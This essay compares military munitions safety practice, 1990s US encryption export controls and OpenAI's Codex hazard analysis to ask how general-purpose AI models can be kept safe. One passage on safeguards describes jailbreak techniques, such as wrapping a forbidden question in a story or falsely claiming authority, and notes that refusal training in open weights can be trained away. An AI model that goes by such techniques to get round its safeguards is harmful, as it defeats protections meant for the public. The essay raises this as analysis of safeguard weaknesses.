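# Where munitions safety practice breaks down for general-purpose AI models, and what carries over

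## How munitions are kept safe, and four things the practice assumes

Munitions are the shells, bombs, missiles, mines and explosive charges that armed forces use. They are made to destroy, and large stocks of them sit close to the people who guard, move and inspect them. Munitions safety practice is the set of design rules, tests, custody, vetting, surveillance and risk sign-off that a force uses to prevent them from causing unintended harm. Depots have still blown up and shells have burst in the barrel, but many soldiers train beside explosives for whole careers without being harmed by their own stocks.

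Some AI models can now help with dangerous work, such as breaking into computer networks. People who think such models are manageable cite the armed forces' safety record with munitions. They argue that if the armed forces can live safely with objects built to destroy, developers and governments can surely do the same with a model. The argument is worth considering because it rests on working institutions with decades of experience. Its weak point is the move from munitions to AI. The record shows what certain practices achieved with munitions, and it supports a conclusion about AI only so far as those practices still work when applied to models.

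### The system safety standard

In the United States, the general method comes from MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). It applies to any defense system, hardware or software, from design to disposal, so it covers radios and aircraft as well as ammunition. Most of the method depends on two definitions. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury, illness, environmental damage, or damage to or loss of equipment or property. A crack in a shell's casing is a hazard, and if it makes the shell explode while a crew loads the gun, the explosion is a mishap. When a shell hits its target and kills enemy soldiers, no mishap has occurred, because the deaths were intended.

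Theft falls outside the definition for the same reason. Someone who steals a crate of shells and sells it to an armed group acts on purpose, and armed forces treat that danger as a security matter, using guards, locks and counts. The division matters for AI because much of the worry about dangerous models concerns users who mean to do harm. For that worry, custody and vetting are more relevant parts of munitions practice than hazard analysis.

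Engineers rate each hazard on two scales. The first is severity, which is how much harm a resulting mishap could do. A hazard belongs in a row of this table if it meets any one entry in that row.

| Severity category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
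| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The scale's highest rating starts at a single death, so a fault that could kill one gunner gets the same rating as one that could level a town. This matters little for a single shell, because the amount of explosive in it limits the damage. A model that could help somebody kill thousands of people has no such limit, so anyone who borrows the scale for AI will probably want to add higher ratings.

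The second scale is probability. Combined with severity, it gives one of four risk levels.

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional: likely to happen at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
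| D, Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable: so unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F, Eliminated: cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

When engineers have measured failure rates, the Department of Defense prefers them to verbal judgments, and it generally treats "improbable" as a probability of less than one in a million. Level F is for hazards that designers have eliminated, and training, warnings or protective equipment cannot move a hazard there.

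A second set of descriptions covers a whole fleet or inventory, because an event that is remote for one item may be expected across the stock. Suppose a defect gives each shell one chance in a million of bursting in the barrel. A crew that fires one round can largely ignore the risk. An army that fires a million rounds has about a 63 percent chance of at least one burst (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000). The Department of the Air Force (2026) therefore treats a probability as meaningless without a period of exposure. Its rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test center, require analysts to state that period in hours, events or service life.

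Once engineers have rated a hazard they look for remedies, and the standard ranks these from most to least effective:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material.
2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as a barrier or an interlock, that interrupt the chain of events.
4. Add devices that detect the danger and warn people.
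5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A high-explosive shell needs its explosive, so designers do most of their work at the second and third steps. They choose a filling that fire or impact is less likely to set off, and a fuze that stays unarmed until the shell has left the gun. Training comes in the fifth and last step because people make mistakes. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on that step alone. The Department of the Air Force is stricter at Arnold, where procedures and training may never be the only control. Its rules give a human error rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for safety-critical work, so a major control that depends on a person cannot bring a hazard below level C. On the general matrix above, a catastrophic hazard at level C is still a High risk.

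### Who signs for the risk that remains

Some risk nearly always remains, and an official has to accept it before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The definition includes no numerical limit, so much depends on who the authority is. The department's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), assigns that authority by risk level. The program manager, who runs the project that develops and buys the system, may accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to an official at the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. High risks go to the top acquisition official of the service or of the whole department.

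A program manager also answers for cost and schedule, which is a good reason to have someone else decide whether to accept the worst risks. Before an official can accept a Serious or High risk, a representative of the units that will use the system, equal in rank to that official, must also formally agree.

Officials must also revisit risks they have already accepted. The Department of Defense requires a new acceptance if mishap reports or experience with similar systems reveal a new hazard, or show that a known one is worse than engineers thought. At Arnold, the Department of the Air Force has officials review High risks every year, the next level down every two years and the lowest every three, and sooner if the system changes.

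### Where software strains the standard

The Department of Defense acknowledges that software fits this scheme badly. Engineers can estimate how often a spring will break from the record of other springs, but they have no comparable record for software written for one application. The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control over hardware. Its five categories range from autonomous software, which can cause a mishap before anything else can intervene, to software with no bearing on safety. The category and the severity of the hazard determine how much checking the software needs. At the strictest level, engineers must analyze requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If a program skips this work, it must record the risk as High, and the program manager must then either pay for the work or prepare the case for formally accepting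 the risk.

Even this substitute is hard to apply to machine learning. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), a paper from Navy warfare centers, points out that existing methods of code analysis do not work on a trained system, and that testing every input would take too long even for a small one. A learned function that could cause a catastrophe would therefore probably fail the strictest level of checking, however hard its makers tried. The paper proposes giving the function less control. Its invented example is a pair of robots that carry a hazardous package to one person in a crowded street, where delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

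Kroll and Berzins (2022), of the Naval Postgraduate School, argue in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the problem starts earlier, with the specification. Testers check ordinary software against a specification of what it should do. In machine learning, the specification is only implicit in the training data and objective, so testers have nothing explicit to compare the behavior with. The Navy robots at least have a single job, which a general-purpose model lacks. The control categories also measure only command over hardware and the supply of safety information to operators, so a model whose danger lies in what it tells a stranger could be rated nearly harmless.

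A new version of the standard might have dealt with some of this, but version E is still in force. The Air Force drafted a version F in January 2021. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that the draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking" and that the draft's own AI criticality matrix was unfinished. By October 2024 a joint working group had a list of 62 gaps in version E. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), explained in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group could still recommend revising the standard, canceling it in favor of one from outside government, or replacing parts of it.

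In September 2023, the department issued an amendment called Change 1. It brought the protection of civilians into safety reviews of future weapons, according to conference slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association. The catalog entry in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended version E as current, and the Department of the Air Force was still using that version in May 2026.

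### One shell, from the drawing board to disposal

The standard is a method of analysis, but most of what keeps a soldier safe from a particular shell happens around the shell itself. A 155 mm artillery round is one example.

Before a munition is mass-produced, the designers freeze the design and the military service tests that exact version to see whether it survives rough handling, heat and cold, and whether it behaves tolerably in a fire. By law, systems that contain explosives must also meet requirements for insensitive munitions, which should not react violently to accidents or enemy fire. Because the test results apply only to the design tested, the Department of Defense has the government keep a record of the exact configuration on which each risk acceptance was based for the life of the system, and the tasks it can assign to contractors include a safety review of later engineering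 changes. The department's engineering instruction also requires any manufacturing process that needs statistical control to have it, or be on the way to it, before a decision to produce.

The factory then makes the shell as part of a lot, a batch produced from the same materials under the same conditions. Inspectors test a sample before the Army accepts the lot. A data card records what went into the lot, and the lot number stays with the shell from then on. Much of the rest of the practice depends on these records, because they let the Army draw conclusions about thousands of shells from the behavior of a few.

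The shell goes from the factory to a magazine, a building or bunker for explosives. Safety rules set minimum distances from that magazine to the next one, to roads and to houses, and the distances grow with the amount of explosive inside. Most of the other practices are meant to prevent an explosion, while these distances limit how many people it can reach if one happens.

The Department of the Army's *The Army Ammunition Management System* (2017), a handbook covering ammunition's whole life, puts explosives siting in the same chapter as physical security, inventories and audits. The Army keeps stock records, vouchers and a document register, and has a checklist for finding the cause when a count is wrong. It tracks some missiles and rockets by serial number, with a procedure for tracing missing numbers, and tracks shells by lot and quantity. Radio tags and satellites can track shipments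 on the road.

The services also screen the people who have access to ammunition, train them and license them for particular tasks. For example, Fort Jackson's *Explosives Safety Management Program (ESMP)* (2025), the rulebook of an Army training base in South Carolina, reserves some work for safety specialists qualified in explosives, soldiers trained as ammunition specialists, or civilian experts in ammunition surveillance.

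When an artillery unit wants the shell for training, it submits a request form, and only someone named on a delegation form may sign for the delivery. Afterward the unit certifies what it fired and returns unfired rounds and residue. The Department of the Army lists the weights of that residue in an appendix, which includes a conversion chart for brass, so a supply point can also use weight to check what came back against what went out. Another form covers lost or damaged items. The Army evidently does not expect its counts to be perfect, since it also runs an amnesty program that brings ammunition back under control by letting people hand in what they should not have.

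The shell may sit in storage for decades, and explosives and propellants change with age. So inspectors examine stored ammunition at intervals, and a stockpile reliability program fires some samples and tests others in the laboratory. Depending on the results, the military can restrict the use of an ammunition lot or withdraw it before anyone gets hurt.

Suppose that another shell from the same lot bursts early on a training range. An older Army course, *Identification of Responsibilities*, describes the response. The unit reports the facts to the local ammunition officer. Working with a surveillance specialist, that officer gathers data for a preliminary report, suspends the lot locally and sends the report to the responsible national command by the fastest means available, even during combat. The national command then sends suspension or restriction notices to all the Army's major commands.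 Crews on other continents stop using shells with that lot number, even if they have never heard of the accident. Investigators work out what went wrong, and the Army releases, repairs or destroys the lot.

According to GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Malfunctions Involving Ammunition and Explosives Policy* (2023), the current regulation on malfunctions extends to foreign and commercial munitions in approved American use, and to rounds that testers fire only to decide whether to accept a lot. In a request held by the National Archives, the Army asked to keep its malfunction files, including suspension actions, until 45 years after it had accepted each lot and shipped it from storage.

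If the shell goes through all these stages without being fired, a facility demilitarizes it by taking it apart or destroying it, and recovers what material it can. The shell then no longer exists, so it can't be stolen or explode.

### Four assumptions

These practices assume certain things about the shell and the people around it. Nobody needs to state these assumptions, because they are nearly always true for a shell.

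The most obvious assumption is that a munition has a fixed purpose. The Department of Defense includes this in its definition of a system, which exists "to perform a designated function within a stated environment with specified results". Engineers look for hazards by examining the intended use and its conditions. Qualification tests make sense because the fielded shell will do the same thing as the tested one, and ageing checks make sense because inspectors know how a good shell behaves. Without a fixed purpose, the list of hazards has no natural end, and a clean test result covers only the uses that somebody thought to test.

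Other practices, including storage distances, locks, counts, suspension and demilitarization, depend on physical custody. They require that a shell be in one place at a time and that somebody know roughly where it is. If a thief takes a shell, the count comes up short. The safety record also depends on custody, more than people who argue from munitions usually acknowledge, because it covers shells that stayed inside the system. Armed forces do much worse with munitions that leave it. Unexploded shells and abandoned mines go on killing people for decades after a war, and suspending a lot has no effect on them.

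The Army also knows who may draw ammunition, trains those people and can punish them. Warnings and procedures are the weakest remedies in the standard's order, and they work as well as they do because the people who read them have passed a course and mostly want to follow them. Malfunction reports depend on the same goodwill, because the reporting system fails when a crew hides an accident. The standard includes the public among those a mishap might hurt, but never as operators.

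Last, the practice assumes a single accountable owner. For any system, some official has the authority to accept its risk, and someone can order every unit in the Army to stop firing a particular lot of ammunition. Even when several services buy a weapon together, the Department of Defense lets only the lead service accept risk. Without such an owner, nobody has both the duty to decide what to do about the hazards in a log and the power to enforce the decision.

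Several practices depend on more than one of these assumptions. Lot suspension is probably the most impressive practice in the system, but it has the most ways to fail because it needs custody, so that the shells can be found, an owner with the right to send the notice, and users who obey it.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, including ones its maker did not plan for. Developers train these models, which include the ones behind today's chatbots, on enormous amounts of text and other data, and the models acquire abilities that nobody specifically programmed. The same model can draft a letter, explain a medical result and find a security flaw in a program. Finding the flaw helps both an engineer who wants to fix it and an attacker who wants to exploit it. Any hazard analysis of such a model has to begin without a designated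 function, a difficulty that already arose in adapting MIL-STD-882E to Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware. The weights are stored as an ordinary computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, where an inventory would show nothing missing. A rival can also gain some of the model's abilities without the file through distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

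Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over a network. The developer can see the traffic, close an account, change the model overnight or withdraw it. Withdrawal is a kind of recall, and its nearest test is the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model in private, alter it and pass it on. The developer may publish a better version later, but it cannot recall copies of the old one.

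Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They also add classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems that detect and block risky requests or answers, and they monitor use for signs of abuse. A hosted model can have all three. With an open-weight model, only the refusal training is included in the downloaded file, and a user with modest skill can often remove it by training the model a little further.

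Safeguards do not fit clearly into the standard's order of remedies. Refusal training changes the product, so it looks like a design change, and a classifier resembles an engineered device that interrupts a mishap. Neither is as reliable as those steps suggest, because users can find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, such as putting a forbidden question inside a story or falsely claiming authority. The calculation for the million shells assumed that bursts happen randomly and independently. But people search for jailbreaks deliberately, and anyone who finds one can reuse it and post it for others to copy. A safeguard that failed once in a million ordinary requests might therefore fail nearly every time for the few users most determined to get past it.

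## Encryption software on the US Munitions List

Weapons law has had to deal with software that anyone could copy and millions of people wanted. Until the end of 1996, the United States classed most encryption programs as munitions and required a license to export them. Export control differs from munitions safety practice because it is meant to keep items out of the wrong hands and does little about accidents. But it depends on the same assumptions about purpose, custody, users and ownership, and encryption software fit none of them well.

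### How a program became a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and an eavesdropper without it can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Compared with that, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Officials used key length as a rough measure of how hard a product's encryption would be for them to break.

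US officials restricted encryption exports because they feared losing intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and a State Department official told the courts that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets, terrorists and drug smugglers hide theirs. Encryption began as a government tool for military and intelligence work, and the law still treated it as one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, last updated in January 2001, virtually all encryption originally fell under the Arms Export Control Act. The State Department ran the licensing, and the NSA advised on it. Courts could not review a decision to put an item on the Munitions List, and officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could already get the same thing elsewhere. As a general policy, the State Department let companies export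 commercial products with 40-bit keys.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a much stronger program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and it spread abroad. The Customs Service suspected Zimmermann of breaking the arms regulations. In a court declaration published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), he described being the target of a criminal investigation for three years and being interrogated without a lawyer at Dulles airport in November 1994. Prosecutors dropped the case on January 11, 1996. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that he had maintained throughout that someone else put the program on the internet. By June, according to *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996), he was chief technology officer of a company selling cryptographic products and was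 asking senators to change the export rules. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have recalled the copies of PGP already in circulation.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein took the dispute to court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the arms regulations covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is hard to reverse. He thought the distinction was absurd because a programmer could build an encryption system from almost any hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to demonstrate this. Its source code, the version of a program that people write and read, took up fewer than four printed pages. The code omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

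The State Department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that Bernstein would need a license to export the source code, a set of instructions in English, and an academic paper describing the method. The department dropped its claim to the paper in June 1995, after Bernstein sued.

The suit relied on the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, rules that make people get official permission before they publish. In December 1996, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the arms regulations' licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the Commerce Department's replacement rules were one too. Under these rules, officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national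 security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

The government had argued that it was regulating what the code did, not any ideas it might also express. Fletcher answered that a little functionality could not remove the code's protection as speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a tool that most people want to use rather than discuss. Judge Bright, who cast the second vote for Bernstein, acknowledged that Nelson's view had some validity.

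The holding was narrow. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on September 30, 1999, to rehear the case, then sent it back to the three judges in January 2000 because the rules had changed. In February, the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein he could now post the code online.

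Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a lasting ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on a course website, but the Commerce Department decided in July 1997 that four of the five programs submitted needed a license. It would let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but an electronic copy of the same book would need a license if it contained controlled software. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The code's function still mattered, but only when a court weighed the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The judges added that national security might be a good enough reason, but the record did not settle the matter, so they returned the case to the lower court.

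### From 40 bits to any length

The executive branch had been loosening its export controls while these cases went on. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. His memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996), cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the market's value to the American economy. Products specifically designed or adapted for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

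Exports of encryption software were still restricted after it moved from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. Posting a program on the internet still counted as exporting it unless the person posting it took precautions to keep it from leaving the country. The Commerce Department's first rule, printed in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30, required a license for every destination except Canada, with exceptions that depended on key length.

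| Rules in force | Key length companies could generally export | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 40 bits | Stronger products for some banks and American-controlled subsidiaries |
| From December 30, 1996 | 40 bits, or 56 bits until the end of 1998 | One-time review; for 56 bits, also a plan to develop or market key recovery |
| After the 1998 changes | 56 bits | One-time review; longer keys for banks, insurers, medical users and some online merchants |
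| From January 14, 2000 | Any length | Technical review for most products; a license for sales to foreign governments, except of retail products |

Key recovery meant that an approved third party would hold a spare key, which officials could obtain with legal authority. Products with this feature could be exported with keys of any length. In effect, the government had accepted that it could not control the spread of the programs and was seeking access to the keys instead. Businesses and privacy groups objected to giving the government this access, and in 1998 the administration stopped requiring exporters of 56-bit products to commit to key recovery.

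On January 12, 2000, the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government users after a technical review, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). The rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect two days later. It let people publish open-source encryption code without review if they emailed the bureau a copy or its internet address by the time of export. Restrictions remained on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

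### Why the controls gave way

Copying defeated the controls on free programs such as PGP, but it does not explain why the government gave up limits on commercial software, which had worked rather well. Software companies had customers, offices and a great deal to lose, so they applied for licenses. Their complaints that making separate versions for home and abroad was impracticable are further evidence that they did not ignore the limits.

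Those limits could lose American companies sales, because a buyer who could not get strong American encryption might buy it from a foreign supplier. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, determined that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not examine the facts about foreign supply without exposing secrets. Philip Karn, who had permission to export a book of encryption code but not a diskette containing the same code, argued in a federal court in Washington that the algorithms were already widely available abroad. The judge declined to second-guess the President on foreign policy. Foreign competition remained a concern, and in the 2000 rule the Bureau of Export Administration promised to protect American exporters from any disadvantage if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption.

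Civilian demand was probably the strongest pressure to loosen the controls. Early relief went to banks, then to insurers, medical users and online merchants, all of which needed to protect other people's data. A bill in the House of Representatives to loosen the controls attracted 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the chamber, but two committees produced much stricter versions and it never passed.

Free-speech law had a more limited effect. The rulings for Bernstein and Junger concerned source code, and neither case produced a lasting appellate judgment that the export rules were unconstitutional. The lawsuits may well have helped to loosen the controls on open-source code in 2000, though the bureau said it made the change because of the open-source approach to software development. No court had ordered the government to let companies sell finished products with longer keys.

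When the US dropped its general controls on encryption, it stopped treating encryption in itself as a weapon. Controls lasted longest where officials could identify a military design or a particular kind of buyer. Encryption built for military systems stayed on the Munitions List, and sales to foreign governments still often needed a license.

### How arms lists recognize a weapon

Export lists still sort software largely by purpose. Kolja Brockmann (2026) of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains how these lists apply to AI. Many governments base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates its members' export controls. A list can name a type of software directly, and it generally also covers software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item.

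A separate test covers technology, which here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This information is controlled only if it is "required" to reach or exceed the performance, characteristics or functions that put the product on the list. Trained models might fall under either heading, since the definition of technical data includes models and formulae.

Suppose a company trains a small model on labeled infrared images so that a missile can recognize tanks. The choice of images, the labels and the finished model all give a licensing officer evidence that the model was made for the missile. Then suppose an engineer at the same company asks a general-purpose model to help debug the missile's guidance code. The general model may be far more capable, but nobody specially designed it for missiles, and the engineer could probably have reached the same performance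 with other tools, so it is hard to call it "required". According to SIPRI, basic machine-learning algorithms usually fail the "required" test for a similar reason, because they have so many other uses.

The tests work better for purely military systems, since many arms makers collect and label their own training data. Loosening them to cover every widely useful model would seriously disrupt ordinary trade and AI development. Software and information in the public domain are also generally exempt, so publishing a model's weights can remove it from the controls altogether. Governments can still use catch-all rules, which cover unlisted items headed for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. But the exporter or the authorities have to know where the item is going, and files sent over a network don't pass through customs.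 Brockmann suggests that governments publish their interpretations of the two tests, add sensitive uses such as facial recognition to the lists, and extend the military end-use rules to more high-risk buyers.

### Is AI too general to control like a weapon?

Critics of arms-style control usually argue against its most ambitious version, the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Horowitz and Kahn, describes that system as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere, which for a bomb means plutonium or enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent for AI, because people can copy its knowledge and software indefinitely. They add that having even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises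 gradually with its performance, leaving no obvious threshold to guard.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, focus more on purpose. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States has based agreements with nearly 50 countries on that distinction. A model's peaceful and harmful uses can't be separated in this way, since a system that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

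Encryption had both features. It was useful to nearly everyone and needed no rare material, and the attempt to control it as a weapon lasted only a few years after civilian demand took off. But the comparison with today's most capable models is weaker in other respects.

A student could write Snuffle alone, while training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero accept that these chips are a finite input that governments could use to limit who builds such models. An argument against this in AI Frontiers is that smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China, other countries may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the computing power a given ability needs. These points can both be true, because a limit on chips may delay a rival's most advanced model without affecting an older model once somebody publishes it. An analysis in Just Security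 similarly concludes that export controls can gain time but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that spreads through open-weight releases. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work against such releases, but only at the right chokepoints.

A bigger difference is where the software runs. Encryption is most useful on the user's own computer, because sending a secret to someone else's server to be encrypted reveals it to whoever runs the server. The developer of a hosted model can control access to it, which the makers of PGP never could. Governments can regulate that access, as the June 2026 order did when it treated access to a model as an export. The developer loses this control if it publishes the weights or they leak.

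Encryption was also mainly protective. As it spread, the government lost some intelligence and ordinary people gained privacy, a benefit that Fletcher stressed in the Bernstein opinion. A model that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so the decision to decontrol encryption is weak evidence about whether it would be safe to decontrol such a model. The encryption episode is better evidence about how software controls fail than about what happens afterward.

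### Are weights speech?

A government that wanted to license the publication of weights would face Bernstein's argument again. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On this view, weights resemble object code, whose status Fletcher left undecided.

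Others focus on what a language model produces. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contends that language models are models of expressive activity, so there is a clear case for treating them as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the outputs are protected because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. If courts accept the first of these reasons, users of a hosted model could object to a restriction even if the weights are not speech.

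Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes an intermediate position. It argues that a chatbot may name a favorite Beatle whom neither its user nor anyone at its developer would choose, so its answer is hard to understand as one person's message to another. The article still allows that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) discusses the same distinction between function and expression that divided the encryption judges.

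Rozenshtein's distinction seems the stronger one for weights as a file, since a person who opened it would see only a vast list of numbers. But researchers do study and exchange weights, and the Bernstein ruling depended on evidence of how people in the field used code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. Based on the Bernstein opinion, those protections might be clear criteria, a firm deadline and prompt review by a court. Even with them, a court that followed Junger could ask whether the rule would reduce the harm, which would be hard to show if people could already download comparable weights from another country.

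## A weapons safety standard adapted for OpenAI's Codex

Export officials look at a program's purpose to decide whether it counts as a weapon, but safety engineers need to know the purpose to work out what could go wrong. In 2022, a team from OpenAI published a hazard analysis of Codex, a model with one main purpose but no firm limits on what people could do with it.

Codex was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A programmer typed a description or the start of a function, and Codex continued it. People used it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through GitHub Copilot, an assistant inside their editing software. OpenAI has since reused the name for a line of coding agents, which are different systems.

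Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, adapted MIL-STD-882E to identify ways Codex could cause harm. The method suited Codex better than it would have suited a general chatbot, and the team tried to restrict the model to code completion. They listed the use of that feature for open-ended text as a hazard. One control they proposed was to check whether an answer contained any code, because an answer without code suggested that a user had drawn the model into conversation.

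### Abilities first, hazards second

The team tested Codex before listing its hazards, an order they acknowledged may seem backward. They explained that ordinary risk assessments depend on unstated knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails. An engineer who analyzes a shell already has that knowledge, but nobody yet understood large language models like Codex that well.

The tests focused on how complex and how general a request Codex could handle. It could usually keep track of two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It could follow a simple rule, such as never dividing by zero, but failed when the rules were more complex and unusual. It failed every task that required several processes to run at once without interfering with each other. It performed best on a single function or module and could not produce anything on the scale of an aircraft's software. It also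 called functions that did not exist, and changing one word in a request could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Interpreting these results required a human expert and considerable effort. The team could not be certain how proficient Codex was, because its performance varied with the wording of the request, the surrounding code and the training data. Still, they could use the results in place of a designated function when they estimated risks.

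### Rating a hazard

Khlaaf and colleagues sorted possible causes of harm into six groups: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, legal oversight, defense and security, and economic and environmental effects. They also defined four losses the model might cause: direct harm; incitement, manipulation or radicalization; discriminatory harm; and errors of judgment serious enough to affect people's lives.

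The team kept the standard's four levels of severity, removed its dollar amounts and added the new losses. "Direct harm" is rated catastrophic, as death is, but the team's definition includes emotional injury, and one of their examples is abusive text that makes somebody suffer. Read literally, the scale gives a cruel message the same rating as a fatal accident.

The team rated probability using five of the standard's verbal levels, from frequent (A) to improbable (E). They would have learned little from applying the standard's separate software categories to Codex, which mostly gave suggestions to programmers, so they used the scale for physical parts and based their estimates on the capability tests. A rating of 2C means severity level 2 and probability level C, and each rating leads to one of four decisions.

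| Decision | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Stop operations and fix the problem immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Upper management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable after management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

The top row is stricter than the Defense Department's rules, which let a senior enough official accept even a High risk.

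The team published three sample entries from their analysis. This one concerns biased code.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Codex completes code in a biased way that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups |
| Trigger | Someone uses Codex to write code that classifies people by gender, race, social class or a similar trait |
| Effect | The code assumes that gender is binary, and the finished application misgenders people |
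| Rating before controls | 2B (critical, probable) |
| Controls | Usage and access policies, blocked completions, documentation, more careful choice of training data |
| Rating after controls | 2C (critical, occasional) |
| Checks on the controls | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and continued evaluation |

The drop from 2B to 2C changes the decision from stopping operations to letting managers choose, but the team had no measurements to support it. They wrote that how far each control reduces a rating was still an open question, and they lacked the data to calculate most of the initial probabilities. The entries are simplified samples and do not show what OpenAI's managers decided, but anyone who used the method for a real launch would have had to base the decision on the method's least certain step.

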